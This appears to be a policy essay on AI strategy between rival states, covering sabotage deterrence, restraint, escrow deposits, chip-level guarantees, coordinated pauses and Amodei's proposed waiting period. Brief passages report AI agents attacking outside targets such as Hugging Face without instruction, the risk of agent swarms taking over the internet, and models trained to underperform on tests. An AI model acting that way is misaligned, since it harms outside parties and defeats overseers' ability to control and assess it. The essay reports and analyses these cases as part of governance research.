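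Hendrycks and Khoja call this the wrong standard. MAIM is a threat to disable a project before it succeeds, so the saboteur does not have to be able to survive an attack and retaliate. The builder does not have to know who was responsible either, because expecting sabotage from somebody already gives it a reason to hold back. They compare MAIM with American efforts to pre-empt Iran's nuclear programme. They also say that the race creates the hair trigger, and that agreed escalation ladders and regular talks would make it less sensitive.

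The reply removes some items from the list but concedes Mazarr's main point. A saboteur does best to act before the target is hardened, and a builder does best to hide the project or finish it before the saboteur acts. Jervis would have recognised this as crisis instability. One defender of MAIM, commenting below Wildeford and Delaney's article, admitted that it is less stable than MAD because visibility is limited and attacks might not work. Of the RAND objections, this one holds up best. Hendrycks and Khoja can still argue that the alternative, an unmanaged race, would be worse, which may be true but doesn't answer the objection that MAIM is unstable.

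The danger would probably grow as laboratories improved their defences. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which favours deterrence over racing, warns that if projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, only the threat of missiles would be left. Rivals would then have no milder option to try first.

The builder can also make threats. According to Wildeford and Delaney, the United States declared in 2018 that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. A Chinese leader might well prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of a nuclear response. Hendrycks and Khoja use much the same American threat to show that vague warnings deter. If such warnings do deter, this one should also deter a saboteur. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) calls for the United States to commit to specific responses, such as sanctions, if another state steals its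 models or attacks its AI infrastructure. Such a policy would make American companies safer, but it would also make MAIM less credible.

### Whether the leader would give way

A threat of sabotage might fail to deter even if everyone believes it. Rehman and colleagues observed that a state loses its AI programme whether it halts the programme itself or a rival wrecks it. If the two outcomes are equally bad for the state, it may as well continue.

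A little algebra shows what the threat has to achieve. Let *V* be the value to the leader of a successful bid, and *q* the chance that sabotage defeats it. Let *L* be whatever the leader loses from a defeated bid beyond the bid itself, such as wasted money or a wider conflict. Let *S* be the value of the slower programme that rivals would have tolerated. The bid is worth making if

(1 − *q*)*V* − *qL* > *S*.

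If *L* and *S* are both zero, as the RAND objection roughly assumes, the bid is worth making whenever it has any chance of success. Suppose instead that *V* is 100 and sabotage works four times in five. With no tolerated alternative, *L* must be more than 25 to deter the bid. If rivals would accept a slower programme worth 10, any *L* above 12.5 is enough. Distinguishing destabilising projects from acceptable use therefore strengthens deterrence as well as protecting bystanders, because a leader allowed to keep a profitable AI industry would risk losing it by making a bid.

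In a related reply, Hendrycks and Khoja argue that threats aimed at the riskiest methods would push a builder towards safer ones, and that a builder that refused to change course would have to spend heavily on protection. They add that MAIM can be useful without preventing superintelligence altogether. That is reasonable, but more modest than the original claim that no power would dare to make the attempt.

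Delaney estimates how likely the whole argument is to hold if the United States is in the lead and China is the saboteur. He gives about a 70 percent chance that China would expect near-total disempowerment if America alone developed superintelligence. If China did expect that, he gives a 60 percent chance that it would take action that set American AI back by at least six months. If it did so, he gives a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying the three gives roughly 25 percent.

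The estimate is useful mainly for showing where the doubts lie. Delaney thinks a determined China could do a fair amount of damage without nuclear weapons. He is less sure that its leaders would be willing to attack, because striking another country's civilian AI is far outside normal conduct and could bring fierce retaliation. China might also see no need to attack if it expects to catch up by copying or stealing. Russia can't compete in AI, so it may have more reason to resort to sabotage.

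Delaney's total of 25 percent is sensitive to small changes in his three estimates. It would be 15 percent if each were ten points lower and 39 percent if each were ten points higher. He presents the 25 percent as the chance that these pressures slow AI by six months or more, but his second premise already includes such a delay, so his first two estimates alone imply a 42 percent chance of one. The 25 percent is the chance that America also gives way. His second premise would fail if the threat of sabotage deterred everyone from racing, since there would then be no attacks, yet this is the outcome Hendrycks and colleagues hope for.

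Delaney also separates the prediction that states will behave this way from the advice that they should. People who accept the prediction but reject the advice would want the opposite preparations. Supporters of MAIM would build remote data centres that rivals can reach, while supporters of an American race would harden data centres and promise severe retaliation. Delaney thinks both camps should fund research into verification.

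### The attacks on Gulf data centres

On 1 March 2026, during Iran's war with the United States and Israel, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon cloud data centres. Amazon said the drones had "directly struck" two sites in the United Arab Emirates, while another landed near a third in Bahrain (Fortune, 2026). The strikes took down two of the three zones in Amazon's Emirati region, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*, which cites the Uptime Institute in calling this the first confirmed military attack on a cloud provider of that size. Kahn (2026) described outages in banking and payments.

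Iran hit the Bahrain site again in July. By early August, Iran and the United States had between them attacked at least five data centres in the region, including one in Iran, according to *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (CNN, in Egypt Independent, 2026). Amazon's damaged sites were still mostly offline in mid-September, more than six months after the first strikes, according to *The Gulf's AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (Hindustan Times, 2026).

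This is fairly strong evidence for one premise of MAIM. A cheap weapon can put a large commercial data centre out of action for months, and an insurance executive told CNN that owners can do little to protect such buildings against bombs and drones. But these sites were within easy reach of Iran. A data centre in Texas or Inner Mongolia would be much harder for a rival to hit, and attacking it would be far more likely to start a nuclear war.

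The attacks provide much less evidence about whether threats can deter a bid for AI dominance, because Iran was not trying to stop one. Iran said it struck in July because Amazon provides cloud services for American military intelligence, and CNN described a broader campaign to inflict economic pain. The fighting had also already begun, so Iran did not have to decide whether to break a peace, the step Delaney thinks China would find hardest. He suggests Chinese attacks on American AI would seem less outlandish if the two countries were already fighting over Taiwan, and the Gulf war fits that view.

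The episode is not encouraging as a test of whether threats work. Early in the war, Iran's Revolutionary Guards published a list of 29 technology sites in the region that they planned to strike, including some belonging to Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. Yet by Iran's account, Amazon was still working for American intelligence in July, after months of disruption in Bahrain. The Gulf states remain committed to AI. Companies can often move data and computing to another site when one goes down, which limits what a single strike achieves. Developers in the region are now considering drone defences and underground construction, which would leave a future saboteur with fewer options short of a heavy attack.

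## The case for reassuring rivals through restraint and resilience

In February 2026, Mazarr proposed a strategy he called Resilient Equilibrium, in which rival states give each other less to fear from their AI. Each also makes itself hard enough to hurt that it doesn't have to rely entirely on the other's word. States can use this strategy as an alternative to MAIM, under which a state threatens to sabotage a rival's AI that it fears.

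### Resilience on a gradual path

Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps over a long period, and to reach some fields well before others. Scientific ideas will still need testing, and new products will still need factories. He argues that in fields such as biology and strategic decision-making, so many causes interact that greater intelligence won't bring proportional gains. If he is right, no state will suddenly become able to subdue the others. The more likely danger is a series of separate harms, such as a terrorist group using AI to invent a pathogen, or a model causing unintended damage. Few of these would come from another great power, so attacking its data centres would not prevent them.

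His strategy has four elements:

- Restraint and reassurance. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, and could cooperate against dangers that both fear, such as AI-assisted bioterrorism.
- Intelligence and awareness. The United States would learn all it could about AI progress in China and elsewhere. It would also watch for misuse and loss of control, and improve its ability to trace attacks to their source.
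- Continued investment. It would keep developing and applying AI, so that it never fell far enough behind to consider desperate measures.
- Resilience, which Mazarr considers the most important. It would disperse, conceal and harden its AI infrastructure, and prepare the rest of society to keep working through disruption.

The promise is the weakest of these on its own, as Mazarr admits, because the two countries trust each other so little. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the race as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does. Both states choose sabotage, even though mutual cooperation brings the highest economic growth. Repeated play made the rivalry worse in Root's model, although it often helps cooperation in such games. The build-up of risks that threaten both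 sides, such as misuse or loss of control, could make cooperation possible.

Some of Mazarr's elements also conflict. Concealed data centres are harder to attack but also harder to watch, so if both countries hide theirs, each will know less about what the other is doing. Hendrycks and Khoja would see hardening without inspections as a sign of hostile intent. Backup sites and better cybersecurity raise less suspicion, because a state can have both and still let others see roughly how much compute it owns.

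Uneven progress is also less comforting than Mazarr suggests, because a state does not need superiority in every field to frighten a rival. An AI that could locate every missile submarine at sea would be enough, even if it were no use in biology. And manufacturing delays give little protection against cyberattacks, because they don't require factories.

Mazarr accepts that beliefs about AI matter at least as much as the reality. In February 2026 he saw little sign of panic. American officials assumed they could stay ahead, and most reports said Chinese experts expected a gradual contest in which spreading AI through the economy mattered as much as having the best model. A startling breakthrough could quickly change those attitudes.

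Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, propose a strategy that relies less on the future going as expected. The United States would make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled forces as these evolve, rather than try to win the race or restrict its pace. In RAND's *AGI Rideout* (2026), a podcast interview, they compare the race to taking a boat through unmapped rapids, where the current sets most of the speed and the crew's main job is to keep the boat upright.

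The name comes from nuclear strategy, where riding out an attack meant absorbing it without having to respond at once. In the 1950s the superpowers feared a surprise attack that would disarm them. By the late 1960s their arsenals could survive one, so leaders had time to think in a crisis. Frelinger and Mueller hope for a similar change with AI, in which a government confident it could cope with a rival's breakthrough would not feel it had to act on the first rumour of one.

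The comparison is helpful but makes the AI strategy look stronger than it is, because missile submarines answered a threat that planners understood well, whereas a rideout strategy has to prepare for weapons that nobody has designed yet. Still, most of the preparation would be useful however AI develops. That matters because, as Matt Chessen argues in RAND's *Maintaining Freedom of Action* (2026), seven standard strategies for superintelligence, including a moratorium, deterrence and acceleration, all rest on unresolved assumptions. RAND's *Toward a Grand Strategy for AI Resilience* (2026) proposes making resilience the central goal of AI policy. Jackson's *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (2026) adds that resilience helps a country compete, because accidents and misuse reduce the gains from AI. A government that cares mainly about winning might find that argument easier to accept.

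Resilience does much less to ease the other side's fears. Better defences for data centres in Texas do not make a Chinese leader who expects American domination any safer. He might even feel worse, since the United States would be harder to stop. To reassure him, the United States would have to change what he expects it to do with its power.

### How much reassurance a rival needs

Patell and Guest call this strategy restraint. The United States would decide not to threaten its adversaries' survival, even if its AI made that easy, and would try to convince them of this decision. It could keep its AI and its lead. It would renounce what Patell and Guest call "trampling", which is using AI-enabled dominance to undermine another country's survival.

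Proponents of restraint argue that it would mainly benefit the United States, because a preventive war with a rival of nearly equal power would be extremely damaging even for the winner. The United States set a precedent during the Cold War, when it at times designed its nuclear forces for stability rather than for the best chance of winning a nuclear war.

The promise only has to keep a rival's fear below the point at which war looks better than waiting. That fear depends on how likely the rival thinks it is that dominance is possible, that the United States will achieve it, and that it would then crush others. Suppose that being crushed would be a loss of 100 for the rival and a preventive war a loss of 20. The rival attacks if it puts the combined chance of all three above 20%, because waiting then has the larger expected loss. The figures below are invented.

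| Situation | Dominance is possible | The US achieves it | The US abuses it | Expected loss | Does the rival attack? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything is uncertain | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 15 | No |
| Dominance is certainly possible | 1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 30 | Yes |
| The same, with American restraint | 1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 18 | No |
| The same, but the US is also certain to achieve it | 1 | 1 | 0.3 | 30 | Yes |

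In the first situation, the rival holds back without any promise. Once it learns that dominance is possible, it attacks, although American intentions have not changed. A modest gain in trust would then be enough to prevent the attack. In the last situation, the same gain is too small, and restraint would have to lower the chance of abuse to 0.2. Patell and Guest therefore think restraint could work under realistic uncertainty but would be very difficult if everyone knew that America was about to become dominant.

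The table's figures assume that an attack is certain to remove the danger. If it would succeed only with probability *s*, the rival gains from attacking only when *s* times the expected loss exceeds its losses from war. Defences that halved the chance of success would cut the benefit of attacking in the second situation from 30 to 15, so the rival would hold back there too. Resilience and restraint can therefore partly substitute for each other. The option of sabotage makes an attack more likely if the rival would lose less from it than from war. If a covert operation would reduce the rival's payoff by only 10, the rival would attack even in the first situation.

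A rival may not need a permanent promise, either, because if it expects to catch up in ten years, it only needs to feel safe until then.

### Why a costly signal can still prove nothing

Two problems make it hard for a future dominant power to reassure its rivals. Patell and Guest call one the power-shift problem. Rivals have to judge from today's signals how the United States would behave once it was far stronger, and penalties that look severe now might look trivial by then. If AI multiplied the size of the American economy, for example, losing a trillion dollars might hardly matter.

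The type-shift problem is that intentions change. An election can bring in a more aggressive government, and power may change the people who already hold it. If dominance were certain and the present government benign, the rival in the example would hold back only if it put the chance of a turn towards aggression at one in five (20/100) or less. If the rival trusted the government less to begin with, a smaller chance of such a turn would be enough to make it attack. In the third situation in the table, a 5 percent chance that a well-meaning government turns aggressive would raise the chance of abuse from 0.3 to 0.335. The expected loss would then be 20.1, just enough to make the rival attack.

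Patell and Guest use a classification by the political scientist Kai Quek to consider four ways a state can attach a cost to its promise.

| Type of cost | When the state pays | Whether its later conduct matters | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | Yes. It pays only if it breaks the promise. | A public pledge that would be embarrassing to break |
| Sunk cost | Now | No | The expense of building a base abroad |
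| Instalment cost | Later | No | The expense of running that base |
| Reducible cost | Now | Yes. It recovers the cost by keeping the promise. | Assets left with a third party |

Tying hands usually relies on reputation. But American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, particularly if the country gained from it. Other states normally punish a state that breaks its word the next time they deal with it, but a truly dominant state might no longer need them. Patell and Guest think breaking the promise would still carry some penalty, since a government might prefer being admired to ruling as a tyrant, but probably too little to make the promise credible.

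Sunk costs fail to reassure a rival because an aggressive government will pay for any gesture that a restrained one would. Suppose that dominance is worth 100 to an aggressive government and nothing to a restrained one, that either would lose 20 in a preventive war, and that the rival will attack unless it sees the government pay for an expensive gesture. A restrained government will pay up to 20, because it gains only the avoidance of war. An aggressive government will pay up to 120, because it avoids the war and later gets to dominate. Both will therefore pay for a gesture that costs 15, while only the aggressive government will pay for one that costs 30.

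The gesture doesn't change later behaviour either. Once an aggressive government has given up *m* to make it, the government gets 100 − *m* if it tramples its rival and −*m* if it holds back, so trampling is better by 100 whatever the value of *m*. Instalment costs have the same problem, because the government incurs them however it behaves.

A reducible cost does change the choice. Suppose the government hands over a deposit of *m* and gets it back only by keeping its promise. It gets 100 − *m* from trampling and 0 from holding back, so even an aggressive government will hold back if the deposit is worth at least 100. The rival still can't tell which kind of government it faces, but it doesn't need to, because either kind will hold back. The deposit also gives some protection against type shifts, since a government that later turned aggressive would still lose it by breaking the promise.

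In theory, a large enough loss of reputation would have the same effect as losing a deposit. A deposit has the advantage of not depending on anyone's opinion, but it has to match what an aggressive government would gain from dominance, which could be enormous.

### Deposits and locks

The most direct way to create a reducible cost is escrow, in which a third party holds the assets. Patell and Guest see three difficulties, starting with when to return the assets. If the United States got them back on a fixed date, it could wait until then to break its promise. Patell and Guest suggest housing many American AI chips in a country over which Washington has little control. American companies could use the chips remotely as long as the United States kept its promise, and the host could seize or destroy them if it didn't.

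The size of the deposit is harder to settle. An amount that Congress would accept today might mean little to a country with powerful AI. The deposit could grow with the economy, or consist of things that AI cannot make more plentiful, such as treasured historical objects. Chips have some advantage over cash because computing power should stay useful in an AI-driven economy, but they become outdated quickly, so the deposit would need topping up.

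An aggressive America might also take its assets back by force. To prevent this, the holder could destroy them as soon as it saw an attack on a rival begin, so that the United States would have to strike the holder and the rival at once. Chips abroad would be within reach of other enemies too, as Amazon's data centres in the Gulf were.

Despite these problems, there is a good reason to work on deposits early. In RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?* (2026), Tobias Sytsma and Alvin Moon model two states that must repeatedly decide whether to race, comply with a deal or cheat in secret. Detecting cheating helps only if there is time to punish it, so verification deters less as AGI seems closer. Shortly before AGI arrives, only penalties that would still apply afterwards may deter anyone. Losing a deposit held in escrow could be such a penalty, if the escrow holder survived.

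A more automatic version would lock or destroy important American assets if sensors detected an American first strike, for example by cutting the power to military data centres. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran had a roughly similar rule. If a party reported a serious breach, United Nations sanctions would return automatically unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. With AI, the obvious danger is a false alarm, which an enemy could try to cause.

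Patell and Guest also discuss foreclosure guarantees, which would make trampling very difficult or impossible. The United States could ensure that its AI lacked the abilities needed for trampling, such as the ability to design new superweapons, or that its AI would refuse to use them even on government orders. Adversaries who were sure of this would no longer have reason to fear that the United States would use AI to trample them.

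Nobody can provide such a guarantee yet. Users regularly get models to do things that developers have tried to prevent. Even a model that never helped with weapons could produce ordinary research that others turned into weapons, or help build a successor without the same limits. A rival would also need evidence that the known models were safe and that no secret ones existed, and the second is particularly hard to prove. Locking values into every future generation of AI might solve some of these problems, but it could also make a mistaken or malicious choice of values permanent.

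A narrower option is to build locks into the weapons. Eric Drexler proposed "active shields" in 1986, meaning weapons that could be used only for defence. A weapon that fires only after an enemy attack has to detect the attack, and both sides would have reasons to feed it false information. It would be much easier to build and check a missile that disables itself on entering a certain country's airspace, because the missile needs only to determine its location. Such locks would reassure a rival only if they covered a large part of the arsenal and the rival could confirm that there were no unlocked replacements.

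### Measures that need no breakthrough

Patell and Guest recommend combining several weaker measures that the United States could start now. Private assurances from diplomats are easy to give, so they prove little, but in regular talks the United States can renew old promises and learn whether the other side believes them. It could also write respect for other countries' sovereignty into model specifications, the documents that set out how a developer wants its AI to behave. A government could get round such a rule by having it changed, but that would take time and might be embarrassing.

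Congress could make a surprise attack harder to order by requiring consultation before any use of force against a foreign state and limiting the president's power to delay reports on covert action. The law would need to be worded carefully to cover an AI-enabled first strike, which might use no troops and end within hours. A 2014 bill covered combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week.

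Congress could also require fuller reports about secret weapons derived from AI. Announcing strict new rules for a type of weapon suggests that the weapon is coming, but Patell and Guest think the benefits probably outweigh this risk.

Better oversight of companies would help too. In the RAND model, a government that cannot see what its own AI industry is doing cannot prove to a rival that it is keeping a deal. Sytsma and Moon therefore treat compute registers, licences and audits as part of national security. They also suggest that a state might help its rival build such a system, since the country that finds transparency more burdensome limits what both can agree to.

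None of these measures would reassure a government that was certain of American dominance and hostility. They make more sense in a case like the third in the table, where a rival is undecided and a small change in its beliefs is enough.

### Building the promise into the chips

Hardware could make some promises hard to break. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) propose sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a "guarantee processor". All data entering or leaving the chip would pass through this processor, which could certify, for instance, that training a model had taken less than an agreed amount of compute, without revealing the exact amount or how the model worked. If someone tried to open the enclosure, the device would erase the secret key it uses to sign certificates, and it could also ruin the chip by blowing microscopic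 fuses.

The guarantee processor could also enforce rules, such as a ban on training very large models that had not passed a safety test. Several states would have to approve any change to the rules with their own cryptographic keys, so none could drop them alone. This would address the type-shift problem, because the rules would still bind a new government.

According to Aarne and Petrie, such devices could help preserve a balance of power. States could cap the compute that goes into any one model, which is relatively easy to check. But better algorithms would keep increasing what a given amount of compute could achieve, and the country with more chips could use its advantage to find those algorithms faster. A cap on tested abilities would avoid this problem, but it would require tests that work even when a developer has trained a model to underperform, and no such tests exist yet.

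States could instead share access to the best models. A leading developer could let another country run its model privately and irrevocably on that country's own secure chips. The hardware would prevent anyone from copying the model or removing its safeguards. Or states could give each other a veto, for example through operating licences that let each bloc shut down much of the other's AI compute. The lagging side could then use the threat of a shutdown to demand a slower pace or a share of the technology. Aarne and Petrie compare this to a less explosive form of MAIM.

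Other methods depend less on the devices. States could limit the total compute in their data centres by tracking chip sales, pool frontier development in one international project, or keep their armed forces at about their present size.

All of these would cost the leader much of its advantage. It would probably prefer what Aarne and Petrie call a sovereignty guarantee, which is close to Patell and Guest's restraint. The leader would keep its lead but promise not to undermine other countries' nuclear deterrents, or not to deploy powerful new offensive weapons. The lagging state has reason to refuse, because by the time an unforeseen weapon appeared, it would be far behind in wealth and technology and have little left to bargain with. It may do better to demand a balance of power early, while its existing strength still gives it bargaining power.

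Petrie and colleagues use a simple model to ask when states would stick to a comprehensive agreement. They find it stable if cheating brings at most a 75 percent chance of winning the race, if states see at least a 10 percent chance of catastrophe without coordination, and if they value victory at no more than about 1.5 times the existing balance. In a rough calculation that counts the existing balance as 1 and defeat or catastrophe as 0, cheating at these limits is worth 0.75 × 0.9 × 1.5, or about 1.01, so a state would be almost indifferent between cheating and complying. A government that valued victory at five times the existing balance would cheat if its chance of winning were above about 22 percent. The agreement would therefore hold best among states that had little desire to dominate, unless inspectors could catch cheats very early.

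The technical obstacles are serious. Petrie and colleagues expect that adequate physical security and verification methods could take several years to develop, and the enclosure would have to resist the best efforts of a major government. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a feasibility review, notes that nobody has built a prototype of a system in which several states must approve a training run. The designers of such a system would have to decide who holds the keys, how much delay is acceptable and what happens if one state doesn't respond. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) points out that older chips would also keep running for years with limited guarantees or none.

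Each side would also worry about hidden weaknesses in hardware made by the other. Aarne and Petrie suggest passing everything through two guarantee processors, one from each bloc, and shutting the device down if their outputs differ. Inspectors could also take apart a random sample of finished devices. Sampling one in a thousand would give them a 63 percent chance of catching at least one of 1,000 compromised devices, and a 99 percent chance if there were 5,000. That is useful against illegal training, which needs many chips. But a thief who needs only one compromised device to smuggle a model out would have a one in a thousand chance of being caught this way.

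Even a perfect device could check only the computation, not its purpose. A model that searches software for vulnerabilities does the same work whether its user means to repair them or exploit them. States would still need inspectors, spies and whistleblowers to find out what the user intends. A country that can make its own chips could leave the system by building new ones without the guarantees. This would take time, and other states could respond before it had enough chips to matter.

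## The case for slowing or stopping under shared limits

Mazarr wants the great powers to live safely with AI at whatever pace it develops. Many people who build frontier AI think the pace itself is the danger, because models could soon improve faster than anyone can learn to control them. They also think no developer can safely slow down alone, so any limit would have to cover all the serious competitors, and somebody would have to check that they kept to it.

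Most advocates of shared limits worry more about losing control of AI than about war. But such limits would also ease the commitment problem Powell described, which arises when power shifts quickly. If the same shift took ten years instead of one, the two sides would have many more chances to renegotiate before either fell far behind.

### Why nobody slows down first

Each week a company holds back, its rivals can release a better model and win over its customers, investors and researchers, as Rodriguez (2026) explains in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*. An example with invented figures shows how this can trap developers who all want to slow down.

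Suppose two developers share a market worth 100, which a catastrophe would wipe out. They get 50 each if they move at the same pace. If only one slows down, it gets 20 and the other gets 80. The chance of a catastrophe is 10 percent if both slow down, 25 percent if one races and 30 percent if both race. The table gives the expected value to the developer making the choice.

| | The other slows down | The other races |
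|---|---|---|
| Slow down | 45 | 15 |
| Race | 60 | 35 |

Each developer does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and get a payoff of 35 each. If both held back, they would get 45 each. A penalty of more than 20 for racing would make holding back the better choice, but a promise alone would not.

Now suppose both developers believe that any racing brings a 50 percent chance of catastrophe. Racing against a slower rival is then worth only 40, so each prefers to slow down if it is sure the other has done so. If it suspects cheating, it will still race. Inspections alone could be enough in this case. The amount of enforcement an agreement needs therefore depends on how dangerous developers think the race is, and they disagree about that.

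In practice, developers act as though they need a guarantee that others will slow down too. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally", according to Business Standard's *Why over 1000 AI researchers want governments ready to slow AI progress*. Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause alone in February 2026. CFR's *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* reports that by June the company was arguing that a meaningful slowdown would require several well-funded laboratories in several countries to take part.

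### Pausing together

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, worked out a procedure for this in *Coordinated Pausing* (2023). Developers would test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model failed, its developer would pause some of its research and notify the others, who would pause related work. They would then study the problem, add safeguards and resume only after meeting agreed safety thresholds. Alaga and Schuett described four versions:

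- Developers publish their test results, and public pressure makes them pause.
- Developers agree among themselves to pause under certain conditions.
- Developers share one auditor, and all agree to pause if any of their models fails.
- The law requires both the tests and the pauses.

Public pressure does little to reduce the temptation shown in the table, since a company that ignores the pressure keeps its lead. A shared auditor would make cheating easier to spot. But competitors who agree to hold back their products can look like a cartel, and a good motive might not protect them in court. Alaga and Schuett singled out antitrust law as an obstacle.

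This is a serious objection to a private pact but not to a law, because legislators can order the pause themselves or exempt companies that take part. It helps explain why later proposals involve governments. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, conceded that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support.

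A law would not fix the scheme's other weakness, which is that a pause begins only after somebody has built a dangerous model. A thief could then copy the model's weights while honest developers were paused.

### Asking for brakes before using them

On 28 July 2026, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to back international work on the technical and regulatory means to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". By 2 August the letter had 1,324 signatures, according to Willison (2026). The signatories included Amodei and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. OpenAI and Anthropic then supported the letter publicly.

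The signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, thought this let so many people sign. Some of them had little in common otherwise. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that Danny Sawyer of Google thought pacing might do more harm than good, but preferred a planned response to a panicked one. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wanted companies to start designing the mechanisms without waiting for the government.

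The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, examined the letter's reasoning and found empirical support for the claim that companies are close to automating AI research. The length of software tasks that models can complete was doubling about every seven months. In a simple forecast, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, projected that more than 99 percent of AI research tasks would be automated by 2032. The evidence on whether automation was already speeding up AI was mixed. Anthropic's measurements showed its recent models on a steeper trend, but in August the research group Epoch AI found no acceleration in its own measurements. The claims that automation is dangerous and that pacing is a good response rested more on argument than on measurement.

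IFP therefore recommends preparing to pace AI research without promising to do so. The government would work out in advance which kinds of automated research pose severe risks, and at what thresholds. If a company crossed a threshold, incentives would steer its chips and staff towards spreading existing AI or making further automation safer. AI might still improve much faster than it does today.

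IFP's 23 recommendations include a budget of at least $84 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, and a data centre built so that outsiders can verify what it is doing. IFP also wants Washington to use its existing AI talks with Beijing to draft joint guidelines and prepare for verification. It chose measures that should be worthwhile even if automated research proves harmless.

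That is a sensible way to act under uncertainty, and people who disagree about the danger can support it. But a means of slowing down that nobody has promised to use gives a rival little reassurance, and some of the recommendations could alarm one. IFP would tighten controls on chips and chipmaking equipment to lengthen the American lead, which would give the United States more time to be careful but also give China more reason to hurry.

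### Amodei's steps and principles

In September, Amodei went further than the letter and wrote that the industry must slow down now. His first reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. His second was that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside targets, including the AI company Hugging Face, without being asked to. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over much of the internet.

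He proposed three steps, which need not happen strictly in order. Every frontier company would accept embedded evaluators, as Anthropic promised to do immediately. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Democratic governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, to the extent that they could verify compliance.

In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) set out five principles for an American law:

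1. Companies assess the risks whenever they start training a new frontier model or using one internally, and disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed outsiders test the models, and regulators can block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk is unacceptable.
3. Every frontier company admits embedded evaluators.
4. A speed limit prevents AI from building its own successors without human involvement.
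5. Regulators stop companies from training or deploying models above certain capability thresholds unless safety has improved to match.

Under Amodei's proposal, a qualified agency such as CAISI would set the thresholds, but he did not suggest any values, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. He wanted the federal law to be a minimum that individual states could exceed, and he did not want compliance to protect companies from lawsuits.

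Amodei combines these limits with pressure on China. He supports restricting its access to advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, and wants measures against model theft and unauthorised distillation, as The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports. China's government dismissed the calls for a slowdown as "fearmongering" from a "Cold War playbook", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'*.

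The members of a coalition of democracies can restrain their own companies without anyone's permission, but their right to set the pace for China is less clear. China has had no part in drafting these rules, and the export controls would keep it behind while it decided whether to accept them. Japan accepted a smaller fleet in 1922, but it helped to negotiate the treaty and got limits on Pacific fortifications in return. China would probably expect something comparable, such as access to leading models or a say in setting the thresholds. Such an offer would be hard to reconcile with the export controls that Amodei wants to keep.

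### How the speed limit would work

Amodei's speed limit is a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which nobody could use a new frontier model "with significantly greater capabilities" to improve the capabilities of later ones. A qualified agency could lengthen the wait substantially. The wait would begin whenever a significantly better model arrived, even if there had been no accident or failed test.

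The restriction is narrower than a ban on training or releasing the new model. A company could still use the model for safety work. Its researchers could also keep using older models to develop new ones, which greatly reduces the delay.

An invented example shows why. Suppose it takes 12 months of unassisted research to develop a new generation of AI, and that each generation doubles the speed of research. Without a waiting period, the next three generations take 6, 3 and 1.5 months. With a two-month wait, researchers start each round with the older model, which is half as fast, and the three generations take 7, 4 and 2.5 months. Each round loses only one month, because the researchers were still making progress during the wait. In general, the loss per generation is

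*w*(1 − 1/*r*),

where *w* is the length of the wait and *r* is how many times faster research goes with the new model than with the old one. If the new model speeds up research by only 20 percent, a 60-day wait costs 10 days.

The rule is attractive partly because it has the most effect when progress is fastest. In the example, the first generation takes 17 percent longer and the third takes 67 percent longer. Someone who doubts that AI progress will accelerate sharply can accept the rule because they would expect it to cause little delay.

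The projected delays are modest. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that a 60-to-90-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model to estimate the 126-day delay to superintelligence.

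A delay of 126 days, about a third of a year, is not enough by Amodei's own standard. He had argued in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Gould and Bostock's figures also suggest diminishing returns, since they put the delay from a 14-day wait at 37 days. Gaining a whole year would therefore probably take a wait of more than six months.

Anthropic has adopted the 14-day version as an experiment, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). It has also postponed the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks. Lifland's model suggests that this postponement would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because other research continues in the meantime.

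A company might also avoid the wait by improving its models in small steps and denying that any step is significant. Lifland's estimates for the longer wait assume that it applies to every incremental improvement, an assumption he calls generous. Wildeford and Delaney raised the same difficulty about threats of sabotage, but a regulator enforcing a wait could at least compare a model with one from several months earlier to measure the combined effect of the small steps.

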